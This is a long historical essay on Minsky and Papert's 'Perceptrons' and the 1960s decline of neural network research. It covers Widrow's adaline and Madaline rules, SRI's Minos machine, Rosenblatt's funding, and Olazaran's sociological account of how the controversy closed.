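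In a passage that Olazaran quotes at length, Minsky and Papert write that the perceptron deserves study despite its severe limitations, and even because of them. They list its virtues as its linearity, its intriguing learning theorem, and its clarity and simplicity as an example of parallel computation. They see no reason to suppose that these virtues "carry over to the many-layered version", but they consider it important for researchers to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Perhaps, they add, someone will discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines, or a profound reason why nobody has produced one.

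Minsky and Papert were right that the learning theorem does not automatically carry over to networks with more layers. Its proof depends on the features staying fixed, so that every correction moves the weights towards a solution by at least a certain amount. If training also changes the earlier weights, the features change too, and a correction for one pattern can alter the features that other patterns rely on. The old proof then fails, but another proof might still exist, and some training method might still work.

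The word "sterile" is ambiguous. The three virtues would mainly attract a theorist, and both discoveries that Minsky and Papert imagine are theoretical. On the narrowest reading, they guessed that multilayer networks would not lead to an interesting theory. Someone deciding whether to build such a network could easily take "sterile" to mean that the network would be useless.

Neither imagined discovery covers a training method that works in practice but has no proof of convergence. Olazaran reports that Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, had already described a procedure of this kind in 1962. It trained two layers of weights, and Widrow had found it "by experiment to work well". He had tried it on a small network with three threshold units in the first layer and one in the second.

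Minsky and Papert had reason to be cautious about their intuitions. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for many years before they began their joint project, yet it "sometimes took years of struggle" to prove that an intuition was true or seriously flawed. Those intuitions concerned single-layer perceptrons, the simplest case, so an untested intuition about more complicated networks was weak evidence, even from people who knew the subject this well.

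### Why the proofs stop at one layer

In their introduction, Minsky and Papert explained that they had chosen such a simple machine because they thought good theories rarely develop without a background of well-understood special cases. They also thought a theory meant to cover everything at once risked "vacuous generality". "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote. Restrictions were needed because an unrestricted feature could compute the whole answer by itself.

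A network with unlimited hidden units can compute any function of an image, because it can have one unit for every possible image. An informative theorem about multilayer networks therefore has to limit something, such as the number of hidden units or the size of the weights, and then show what the network cannot compute. The need for such limits was a good reason to begin with one layer, but it was not evidence against networks with two.

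The introduction defines one machine that is close to a multilayer network, which Minsky and Papert called a Gamba perceptron. Each of its features is a threshold unit connected directly to the points of the image, and may depend on all of them. A network with one layer of hidden units has the same arrangement, but training also adjusts the weights of those units, whereas a perceptron's features stay fixed.

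The parity theorem does not prevent such a machine from computing parity. Suppose the first feature outputs 1 if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on up to the total number of points. Each feature is a threshold unit. Their weights are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. If three points are on, the first three features output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, the sum is 0. This works for any number of points, with one feature per point and no weight larger than 1 in size.

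This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that at least one feature depend on every point, and here they all do. But it means that order, the book's measure of difficulty, is not very informative about Gamba perceptrons or networks with hidden units. To show that a task was hard for them, one would have to prove that it needs an impractical number of units, and the theorems about order do not prove this.

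### What both sides already knew

The perceptron that computed XOR in the previous section had a feature that output 1 only when both inputs were on. This feature is AND, which a threshold unit can compute, so the perceptron is also a network with one hidden unit. Researchers already knew before *Perceptrons* that such a network could compute XOR.

Olazaran points to a review of the field that J. K. Hawkins published in 1961, in the same volume of an engineering journal as Minsky's survey *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*. Hawkins used AND and XOR to show what a single threshold unit can and cannot do. He noted that the share of logical functions it can compute becomes vanishingly small as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs it can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, but with four only 1,882 of 65,536. Hawkins knew that networks with several layers could compute any logical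 function, but he also noted that no one had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers.

Nils Nilsson, who worked on a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute, reached the same conclusion in 1965. He wrote that there were no efficient rules for training all the layers of a multilayer machine. Rosenblatt had listed the same problem in 1962.

Minsky made much the same objection in his 1961 survey. Olazaran quotes him as writing that perceptrons had no facilities "for obtaining better-than-chance properties", by which he meant useful features. A machine with randomly wired features can learn how much weight to give each one, but it cannot improve them. A method for training hidden units would let it improve them.

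Minsky and Papert agreed with Rosenblatt about what multilayer networks could represent, and that nobody had a satisfactory way to train them. They disagreed about whether anyone was likely to find one. Rosenblatt thought the search was worth years of work, while Minsky and Papert guessed that it would lead nowhere.

### The authors' motives

The best-known account of why Minsky and Papert wrote the book comes from Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile of Minsky in *The New Yorker*. Bernstein wrote, in a sentence that Olazaran quotes, that the pair "set out to kill the perceptron, or, at least, to establish its limitations", and that Minsky regarded this as "a sort of social service" to artificial intelligence. The words are Bernstein's summary of his conversations with Minsky. People who quote only "set out to kill the perceptron" leave out the much milder alternative that follows it.

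Minsky gave Olazaran a more specific reason. By about 1965, he said, researchers who did not seem to be making progress with their machines were trying to get money to build bigger ones. He and Papert therefore tried to work out what machines could do if signals travelled only forwards, without loops.

Papert confirmed in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research". He wrote that he and Minsky were partly motivated by seeing money and effort go into misleading attempts to put connectionist methods (networks of simple units with learned connections) to practical use. But he attributed most of their motivation to broader concerns, such as how to judge the first results of an ambitious field, which needs some romanticism to get started and some rigour to show whether it is making progress.

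In the book's introduction, Minsky and Papert described a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a holistic misconception, the belief that a network stores what it has learned throughout its structure and succeeds through the activity of the whole. They suspected that the successes were usually due to some relatively small part of the network. They also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results.

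The book's tone is harsh in places. Minsky and Papert dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and said that they would not usually name the works they criticised. Readers had to guess which research they meant, and could easily assume they meant all of it. In the same paragraph, however, they defended the early enthusiasts, saying that the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been much more in the wrong.

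Minsky and Papert also had their own approach to promote. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), they wrote that the core of their view was that thinking is based on symbolic descriptions and on processes that manipulate them. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency partly funded their laboratory, under a contract monitored by the Office of Naval Research, which had also funded Rosenblatt's work.

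This matters for the conjecture but not for the theorems, which anyone can check. It rests on intuition, so readers have to trust Minsky and Papert's judgment, and both men had reasons to hope the conjecture was right.

### From conjecture to verdict

Olazaran found that people widely read the book as showing that the whole neural network approach, including multilayer networks, was not worth pursuing. Papert agreed, and blamed the culture of artificial intelligence, in which he included himself and Minsky. In his view, researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they took a study of a mechanism's limits as a judgement on the mechanism itself. Papert wrote that he and Minsky had instead asked what neural networks are good for.

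The book's wording partly supports him. The authors called their view of multilayer networks an intuitive judgement and invited others to reject it. On page 227, they also asked whether their theorems meant that machines to recognise the patterns in question would be hard to build, and answered "No". They meant that ordinary computers could do it, which was hardly encouragement for neural networks, but the answer shows that they knew how far their results extended.

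Papert also claimed that more than half of the book consists of "pro-perceptron" findings, which depends on what one counts. The results on convexity and the Euler number are favourable and were surprising at the time, but they do not change the book's purpose, which Minsky and Papert described in 1969 as explaining why a general-purpose perceptron had little chance with tasks of high order. Papert was also writing after neural networks had become popular again, and Olazaran observes that he and Minsky by then had an interest in distancing themselves from the rejection of the field.

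Minsky and Papert are easier to fault for their choice of words. Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for a large family of networks, including some with several layers and some with connections within a layer. They kept the name in recognition of his work but used it only for the single-layer machine. Their proof that no perceptron of limited order can recognise connectedness therefore applied only to single-layer machines, not to everything Rosenblatt called a perceptron. A reader who knew the word from his work or from the newspapers could easily miss the difference.

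Some contemporaries also remembered Minsky and Papert making stronger claims in person than in print. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network researcher and MIT professor from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 that they had "actively promulgated sweeping conclusions about the entire field". Olazaran quotes him at length, including his complaint about their "political hostility" to his work. Grossberg was hardly neutral, but he was describing what he had seen at MIT, and the book's more cautious wording doesn't show that he was wrong.

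Minsky later described the result as though it covered networks with many layers. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview from January 2011, he said that a machine that just passes signals from one layer to another cannot count the objects in a picture, and that doing so requires internal loops. He called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the limitation. The 1969 book contains no such theorem about multilayer networks. The claim is also false unless the network's size is restricted, because a network with enough hidden units can compute any function of a fixed number of points.

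Minsky's spoken recollection, from more than 40 years afterwards, deserves limited weight. He also complained in the interview that there had been no further progress in understanding the limits of many-layered networks without loops, which fits badly with the idea that he had already proved them. Still, readers who mistook the conjecture for a proof were making a mistake that Minsky eventually made too. The book's text does not justify the mistake, but its terminology and its sweeping dismissal of earlier work made it easy to make.

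A newer simplification reduces the book to XOR. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a library exhibit page, describes the perceptron's trouble with functions such as XOR as one of the primary issues the book identified. The page omits what was new in 1969, the theorems about how large a perceptron's features must become as the image grows.

### Replies and reviews

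At least one early reader saw the book as belonging to the beginning of a field, not as a verdict on it. *Perceptrons, An Introduction to Computational Geometry* (1972), a review in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, called the book a "very interesting and penetrating study" of what perceptrons can express. The reviewer described the subject as still quite new and thought researchers were only then making its most important discoveries.

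H. D. Block, a mathematician at Cornell University, replied from Rosenblatt's side in a 1970 review. He was not impartial, since Rosenblatt had thanked him in 1962 for contributing ideas, suggestions and criticisms to the perceptron programme.

In the review, as Olazaran quotes it, Block's main complaint was that Minsky and Papert had studied the wrong machine. "What the Perceptronists took to be a temporary handhold," he wrote, "Minsky and Papert interpret as the final structure." He argued that an enthusiast would not regard the single-layer perceptron as typical and would be more interested in networks with several layers, feedback and cross-connections. Block conceded that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse, but he found the convergence theorem encouraging because it showed that even the simplest adaptive networks could improve.

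This is fair as a description of Rosenblatt's programme, which had included more complicated networks since at least 1962. It is less fair to Minsky and Papert, who presented the perceptron as a first case for a theory of parallel computation. But they did call the next step, to networks with more layers, sterile, and Block had little evidence against that judgment. He admitted that work on these networks had been difficult, but argued that they might be "rich in behavioral possibilities" once the mathematical tools became available. He cited papers by Rosenblatt, Grossberg and others to show that people were working on the problem. This was enough to conclude that the potential of such networks was mostly unexplored, but not that it was large.

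Block also argued that parity and connectedness were the wrong tests. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it was virtually impossible to tell which was which by looking. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he would accept a machine with human weaknesses, and would even count it against a machine if it did better than people.

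This argument works well for parity but is weaker for connectedness, because people can easily judge some figures that a perceptron cannot. Most people can see straight away whether each of the three-bar figures in the proof about limited diameter is in one piece. People can also settle the harder cases by counting the dots or tracing the spiral, so a full model of the brain would have to explain how they do it. Minsky and Papert had remarked that only the most advanced animals can grasp connectedness, and took this as a sign that doing so requires more than simply adding up signals.

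The argument also does not make the perceptron more useful as a practical device. Olazaran notes that neural network researchers tended to switch between two standards. They did not worry about whether a machine resembled the brain when it worked well, but when it failed, they pointed out that people fail too.

Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". He thought the book was good mathematics but largely irrelevant to his group, whose networks were much more sophisticated.

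Widrow exaggerated the first point. The book also proves what perceptrons can do, and its definition allows any kind of feature as long as it is small. He was right that the theorems did not apply to his own machines. In his Madaline, several threshold units with adjustable weights fed a fixed unit that combined their outputs. If each adjustable unit receives every input, a limit on order does not restrict the machine.

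Olazaran reports that Widrow and a colleague added a more interesting argument in 1990. They wrote that a single unit's inability to compute every function is in a sense a strength. A network that can fit anything could memorise its training examples, whereas one with less capacity is more likely to generalise to new ones. This is a good reason not to want unlimited capacity, but it does not help with a task that the network cannot represent.

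Widrow's experience with more sophisticated networks was not evidence against the conjecture either. He could train the first layer of a Madaline because he knew in advance what the fixed second unit would do with that layer's outputs. He told Olazaran that his group had no general rule for adapting the first layer when both layers could change.

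## What had happened to neural network research by 1969?

By the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, Widrow's group at Stanford had given up looking for a general way to train two layers of weights, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had moved to symbolic AI. Of the three main early projects that Olazaran describes, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks, and his funding was shrinking. But Minsky and Papert had been presenting their criticism for several years by then, so the publication date alone doesn't show whether the criticism or the decline came first.

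### Gradient descent at Stanford

In 1960, Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published their learning rule for a threshold unit they called an adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron". An adaline outputs +1 if its weighted sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise, with the threshold treated as one of the weights.

Rosenblatt's rule compares the correct output with the unit's actual output, whereas Widrow and Hoff's rule, the least mean squares (LMS) algorithm, compares the correct output *t* with the weighted sum *s*, before the unit converts the sum into +1 or −1. The error on a pattern is (*t* − *s*)². This error changes at a rate of −2(*t* − *s*)*x*ᵢ as weight *i* increases, so the rule reduces the error by adding η(*t* − *s*)*x*ᵢ to the weight, where *x*ᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies and η is a small positive number. This method of taking small steps down the slope of the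 error is called gradient descent.

If the correct output is +1, the sum is 0.3, the input is 1 and η is 0.1, Widrow and Hoff's rule adds 0.07 to the weight. Rosenblatt's rule would change nothing, because a sum of 0.3 already produces the right output. Widrow later recalled, in a passage Olazaran quotes, that he and Hoff had used their rule for several months before realising that it followed the gradient.

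Widrow and Hoff's hardware was also more compact than Rosenblatt's. An adaline was the size of a small suitcase. They stored each weight in a "memistor", a resistor about a centimetre long whose resistance they adjusted by electroplating.

### Why training stalled at the hidden units

Widrow and Lehr explain in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) that the LMS algorithm needs a correct value to compare with a unit's sum, and that hidden units have no such value.

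Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the network's final error. This doesn't work for hidden threshold units, because a slight change in one of their weights usually has no effect on the error. Suppose a hidden unit's sum is −0.7, and a small increase in one weight raises it to −0.69. The unit still outputs −1, so the final error stays the same. The slope of the unit's output is zero at every sum except 0, where the output jumps from −1 to +1 and has no slope.

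Widrow and Hoff avoided this problem for a single unit by measuring the error before the jump. This was impossible for a hidden unit because nobody knew what its sum should be. Winter and Widrow note in *Madaline Rule II* that even backpropagation, which later trained multilayer networks, cannot train adalines because it needs units whose output changes smoothly.

A large enough change in the weights will still flip a hidden unit's output. The problem is choosing which unit to flip.

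### The Madaline rule

Widrow's group found a way to choose which adalines to adjust in one special case, the Madaline ("many adalines"). Its fixed output unit combined the adalines' outputs by majority vote, AND, or OR.

Suppose five adalines vote, with sums of 1.1, 0.6, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.4, and the correct answer is +1. Three of them output −1, so the network is wrong by one vote. The Madaline rule picks the adaline with the sum of −0.2, because it needs the smallest change of the three that voted wrongly, and adjusts its weights until its output becomes +1. Winter and Widrow call this the principle of minimal disturbance. Smaller weight changes make the network less likely to lose its correct responses to other patterns.

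The rule worked fairly well. William Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, studied it in his 1962 dissertation. Winter and Widrow write that he showed the rule would reach a solution if one existed, as long as the patterns did not come in a repeating cycle. Olazaran, drawing on publications from 1962 and 1965, says only that the rule could usually find one. Olazaran's weaker claim is safer because it comes from accounts written much closer to the work. The group also built a Madaline with 1,000 adjustable weights and used it for pattern recognition.

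The rule depended on the fixed output unit. In a majority vote, changing any adaline's output from −1 to +1 moves the result towards +1. If the output unit's weights are also adjustable, some may be negative, and the same change could move the result towards −1. The output unit's own weights may also have caused the error.

Winter and Widrow describe a choice between two ways to correct a wrong answer. One can adjust the output unit, which is easier, or change what the hidden units send to it. Adjusting the output unit may not work. For example, if two hidden units copy the network's two inputs, the output unit has to compute XOR by itself, which no setting of its weights can do. The hidden units then have to change, but an error on a single pattern isn't enough to show this. Changing them may also spoil correct answers to other patterns or from other output units.

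Widrow's 1962 procedure for networks with two adjustable layers looked for the smallest number of changes to the first layer that would correct the output. It adjusted the second layer only if no combination of changes to the first worked. The procedure succeeded on a network of four units, and Widrow's group then tried it and many variants on larger networks. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule.

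The problem was still hard when Widrow returned to it in the 1980s. He and Winter developed a rule that flipped the outputs of the least certain hidden units, first one at a time, then in pairs and larger groups, and kept any change that reduced the number of wrong outputs. They tested it by having one network imitate another, so they knew a perfect solution existed. The rule still rarely learned the whole training set, although it sometimes came close and often generalised well. Researchers in the 1960s would probably not have solved the problem through persistence alone.

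### From neurons to filters

The LMS algorithm was much more successful outside neural networks. Widrow and Winter explain in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition* that an adaptive filter, which adjusts itself to clean up a signal, uses the same weighted sum as an adaline. The filter's inputs are successive samples of one signal, and its output is the sum itself, not +1 or −1. Gradient descent works because the filter has no hidden units and its output has no jump.

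Widrow's group used the algorithm to build antennas that learned to be less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky and his colleagues used adaptive filters to correct the distortion of individual telephone lines, so that the lines could carry data faster. By the late 1980s, according to Widrow and Winter, all high-speed modems contained such filters.

Widrow and Lehr say that the Stanford group turned to this work after it failed to train several layers. The date of the change is less certain. Widrow told Olazaran that his enthusiasm for neural networks had already dropped when Hoff left for the chip maker Intel "in about 1965 or 1966". But Intel was founded in 1968, so he must have misremembered either the date or where Hoff went. Widrow and his colleagues published their work on adaptive antennas in 1967, which is firmer evidence that the move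 was under way by then.

### Minos and Shakey at SRI

The SRI project grew out of a visit by Rosenblatt in about 1959. He was looking for engineers who could make a better adjustable weight than the Mark I's motor-driven potentiometer, and he interested two of them, Charles Rosen and Ted Brain. The US Army began funding their machine, Minos, in April 1960.

Biologists had recently found that the early stages of vision in cats and frogs pick out particular features, such as lines, so the SRI group designed the features for Minos instead of using Rosenblatt's random wiring. In the first version, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the image. Each copy passed through a different photographic mask to a photocell, which measured how much light got through. The machine converted each measurement into a yes-or-no signal.

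Minos sent all 100 signals to each of 66 threshold units, which gave it 6,600 adjustable weights, stored in magnetic cores. Each group of eleven threshold units fed one of six fixed output units, which took a majority vote. Minos therefore resembled six Madalines side by side. It had more adjustable weights than any other neural network machine of the period, but only one layer of them.

A later version had 1,024 lenses, enough to repeat each of the 100 masks about ten times in different positions and orientations. If any copy of a mask produced a signal, the machine counted that mask's feature as present. This was meant to let it recognise a shape wherever it appeared, which Rosenblatt's basic machine could not do.

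The published results are sparse. In one early test, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, five versions of each of 15 symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass, or roughly 7 per cent, when the projector broke down after 75 passes and ended the test. These were errors on the training slides, so the test did not measure how well Minos handled new ones. Olazaran found the project's reports too incomplete to judge the machine's performance, though he thought the results could not have been very encouraging. In their final report, the researchers singled out overlapping figures as a problem that still needed new techniques.

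The work on Minos ended in 1965, and its last contract expired in January 1966. The group had never found a way to train a second layer. Rosen told Olazaran that money was running out and that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". Nilsson still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but he thought the group had taken them about as far as it could.

The researchers' next project was a mobile robot, later named Shakey. It used a television camera, an internal model and a planning program to find its way around a room of large blocks. To learn LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, they hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students. Rosen recalled that it took up to two years to persuade the Advanced Research Projects Agency to pay for the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. By 1969 SRI had become a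 leading centre of symbolic AI.

### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons at Cornell University. His most ambitious project was Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak. It was named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki, and its equipment filled a large room. According to Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, it was supposed to notice a mouse running across the room and say what it had seen. Rosenblatt also worked on memory in rats and on a way of detecting planets around other stars.

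Rosenblatt never got the money he wanted for large machines. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for his funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office rarely supported big projects. Yovits also thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Yovits's colleague Marvin Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" *Perceptrons* came out.

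O'Brien gave a different account in a 1971 memorial tribute. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier, but the money had since "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision attached to the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research of direct military relevance. The two accounts are compatible, because Denicoff was talking about new money and O'Brien about existing grants. If O'Brien was right about the cause, some of the losses came after *Perceptrons*. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the cuts happened.

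Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Some researchers continued to work on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg, who had only recently begun. But the three groups that had built the best-known machines of the early 1960s had all stopped.

### When the criticism began

Widrow's group and SRI had both changed direction before 1969, so the printed book cannot have caused either change. But its argument had circulated long before the book was printed.

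Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had gone to the same high school in New York, argued about perceptrons at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In his 1961 survey, Minsky wrote that networks with simple random connections could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". This was an early form of the connectedness problem in *Perceptrons*, which was published eight years later. He did not yet have a proof and argued only that random wiring was very unlikely to produce the right features.

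Other supporters of symbolic AI also dismissed neural networks in print. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left them out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers. Olazaran quotes their explanation that progress in neural network research was "barely discernible".

Minsky and Papert started their joint project when Papert arrived at MIT in 1963. They drafted the book after about three years, but kept finding loose ends, which delayed it. Meanwhile they gave talks and circulated preprints. The following dates show how this overlapped with the work of the other groups:

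| Date | Minsky and Papert | Neural network groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Minsky publishes his survey | Widrow's group and SRI are developing their first machines |
| 1963 | The joint project begins | SRI starts its second Minos contract |
| From about 1965 | They give talks and circulate preprints | Work on Minos ends; Widrow's group is turning to filters |
| April 1966 | They present results to the American Mathematical Society | SRI's last Minos contract has expired |
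| October 1966 or 1967 | They take part in a workshop in Puerto Rico | SRI is working on its robot project |
| 1967 | *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* appears | Widrow's group publishes its work on adaptive antennas |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears | Rosenblatt is still working on perceptrons |

Minsky and Papert date the Puerto Rico workshop to 1967 in their book, but Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, dates it to October 1966. On either date, both the workshop and the presentation to the American Mathematical Society came after SRI's Minos contract had expired. If Minsky and Papert's criticism influenced SRI's decision to give up neural networks, it must have been through the earlier talks, preprints and private conversations.

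Minsky and Papert's argument could have influenced researchers before the book was published. Richard Duda, a member of the SRI group, told Olazaran that Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well. Early neural network researchers also confirmed to Olazaran that many of the book's points had affected the field before publication. They were speaking more than 20 years later, when the book was famous, and may have overestimated its early influence. Still, given their testimony and the dates of the talks, the book's 1969 publication date does not show that its argument came too late to matter.

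## Did the book cause the decline?

Two of the three main groups had changed direction before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, so the printed book did not start the decline of neural network research. It could still have turned a slowdown into a general retreat, or kept researchers away longer than the technical problems alone would have. People who lived through the period disagree about this, and many of them gave their accounts only after neural networks had become popular again in the mid-1980s.

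### The claim that the book killed the field

Some teachers still present the book as the cause. *Historical Context and Timeline*, an undated university course page, calls the episode a cautionary tale about how "a single influential book" can redirect a field. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an engineer and neural network entrepreneur, alleged in his textbook *Neurocomputing* (1990) that Minsky and Papert had campaigned to discredit neural network research and divert its funding to AI. Teuvo Kohonen, a Finnish researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1970s, remembered being told that the area was dead.

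Kohonen's recollection is evidence that the verdict had spread, but not of who spread it. Hecht-Nielsen's charge is consistent with Minsky and Papert's statements that they disliked seeing money go to perceptrons, but even if they wanted to redirect that money, they may not have succeeded.

In 1988 Papert mocked the story that the book caused the decline by retelling it as a fairy tale. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has two daughters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial daughter wants all of Lord DARPA's money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen who set out to kill her sister. (DARPA is the later name of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA.) Papert thought the story's romance added a little to the excitement around connectionism.

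Before the revival, however, Minsky himself had credited the book with causing the decline. In Bernstein's 1981 profile, he said that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, but "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and proved all the easy conjectures, leaving nothing for students to do. As a result, he said, ten years went by without another significant paper on the subject.

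Minsky and Papert had already proved the accessible theorems about perceptrons, so a student looking for a theorem to prove might well have avoided the subject. That could explain why work on the mathematics of single-layer perceptrons slowed down. But it does not explain why engineers stopped trying to train multilayer networks, since the book left almost every question about those open.

In October 1989 Minsky told Olazaran that SRI had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s and that the project was "really dead" by then. If so, there was little left for a book published in 1969 to stop. This fits his earlier account only if most of the damage came from the talks and preprints that preceded the book, or if "dead" was an exaggeration. It was at least partly an exaggeration, because Rosenblatt was still building a perceptron at the time.

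### The claim that the field was already empty

The researchers who left mostly gave their own lack of progress as the reason. Widrow told Olazaran that, if anything, lack of progress was why he had switched to adaptive antennas, which he could prove mathematically would work. Rosen called training more than one layer the "most critical" problem at SRI.

The SRI group also saw better results elsewhere. Richard Duda and Peter Hart were impressed by a program that Larry Roberts wrote at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1963. It converted pictures into line drawings and compared these with stored descriptions of block shapes. Researchers who took this approach aimed to describe the objects in a scene, whereas a perceptron could only classify a whole image. Hart, who joined SRI in 1966, said that by the late 1960s the neural network approach had "intellectually run out of esteem".

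Rosen, at SRI, complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of" his group's perceptron business, and Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had considerable influence on the group's decision to stop. But the group's own difficulties gave it strong reasons to stop even without Minsky's criticism.

It is also unclear how many researchers were in the field to begin with. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and Minsky wrote of several thousand papers. Olazaran concentrates on three main projects. In *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write that few people ever built such learning machines. These descriptions may all be accurate, because a group could write papers or run simulations without building a machine. But if there were a hundred groups, the departure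 of two famous ones does not show that everyone left.

The witnesses had interests too. Researchers who had left neural networks had reason to present leaving as sensible, especially once others had made the networks work, while those who had stayed had reason to emphasise the opposition they faced. Grossberg, who stayed, wrote that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility.

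Statements from before the revival are therefore especially useful, because their authors did not yet know that neural networks would succeed:

| Year | Witness | Explanation or dating |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Richard O'Brien, Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell | The Mansfield Amendment cost Rosenblatt his grants |
| 1981 | Minsky | The book put a stop to papers on perceptrons |
| 1983 | Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI | Symbolic AI had separated from its rivals by about 1965 |
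| 1989 | Minsky | The perceptron project was dead by the mid-1960s |
| 1989 | Hart | The approach had lost its standing by the late 1960s |
| 1989 | Grossberg | Minsky and Papert's hostility held back work in the 1960s and 1970s |
| 1990 | Hecht-Nielsen | Minsky and Papert campaigned to redirect the money |

The witnesses disagreed even before the revival. Only two years after the book came out, O'Brien blamed a change in military funding, though a memorial tribute was hardly the place for a full analysis. Newell, writing about AI as a whole, had no obvious reason to defend or attack *Perceptrons*. He dated the decline to 1965, which shows that people did not invent the early decline after the revival to explain away the book.

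### Olazaran's account

Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's work ended a dispute that it did not logically settle. He relies on two concepts from the sociology of science. The first is interpretative flexibility, which Olazaran (1993) defines in the words of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie: no knowledge has an "absolute warrant, whether from logic, experiment, or practice". There are always grounds for challenging a claim, so a scientific dispute could in principle go on forever.

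Sociologists say a dispute reaches closure when a community stops treating the question as open, even if some people still disagree with the accepted answer. Olazaran looks for the causes of closure in social factors, both among researchers and in the wider society.

Researchers could accept every proof in the book and still disagree about what the proofs implied. Block, for example, accepted them but argued that parity and connectedness were the wrong tests.

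Olazaran contrasts his view with that of the philosopher of science Larry Laudan, for whom an unsolved problem counts against a theory once a rival theory has solved it. By this standard, parity and connectedness counted against perceptrons as soon as ordinary programs could solve them. Olazaran objects that scientists with different goals, such as modelling the brain or building useful machines, disagree about which problems a theory has to solve.

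He found even more room for disagreement about multilayer networks, because Minsky and Papert had only an intuition that these would be sterile, and Block only hoped they were wrong. He called Minsky and Papert's invitation to reject their judgement an insurance policy in case somebody later found a training method. That may be right, but they would have written much the same thing if they were honestly unsure.

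*Perceptrons* went largely unanswered because few people were in a position to respond. Widrow did not consider it practical to go back to neural networks, the SRI group had changed sides, and Block's review remained the main reply from Rosenblatt's camp.

A closed dispute is hard to reopen. New researchers learn the winning side's methods and build on them, while the losing side has no comparable results to show. Olazaran points to a 1976 paper in which Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for symbolic AI. This argument is weak if the competitors have lost their funding, because a hypothesis will stay vague if nobody can afford to develop it.

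In the accepted account, which Olazaran (1996) calls the "official history" in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that causation ran largely the other way, and that people accepted the book as proof that neural networks had failed because symbolic AI was already becoming the established approach, with its own system for distributing money and authority.

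### Money and computers

This argument requires evidence that symbolic AI had more resources before the dispute ended. Denicoff, of the Office of Naval Research, gave Olazaran rough figures for the 1960s. His office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, presumably per project, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale and failed to get it from the National Science Foundation as well.

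Cardon and colleagues, citing a 1982 study by James Fleck, report that a small circle of researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI funding that ARPA and the Air Force granted between 1964 and 1974. A symbolic AI researcher at one of these universities therefore had access to money that Rosenblatt did not. The figure leaves out other sponsors, such as the Navy and the Army, and does not show how much neural network researchers asked for.

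Denicoff's figures are hard to reconcile with O'Brien's statement that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. O'Brien spoke of several agencies, and his total may have included Rosenblatt's research on memory in rats. However, Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding, believed that the Office of Naval Research was Rosenblatt's main, perhaps only, source of support. Without the grant records, it is unclear how much funding Rosenblatt had to lose.

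Denicoff thought ARPA had turned Rosenblatt down because his work promised no large practical benefit, but this was probably not the whole reason. According to Cardon and colleagues, Joseph Licklider, an ARPA official who strongly supported symbolic AI, justified projects in that field by citing military applications that were still hypothetical. ARPA's managers may have cared more about whether they trusted the person promising an application than about whether it existed.

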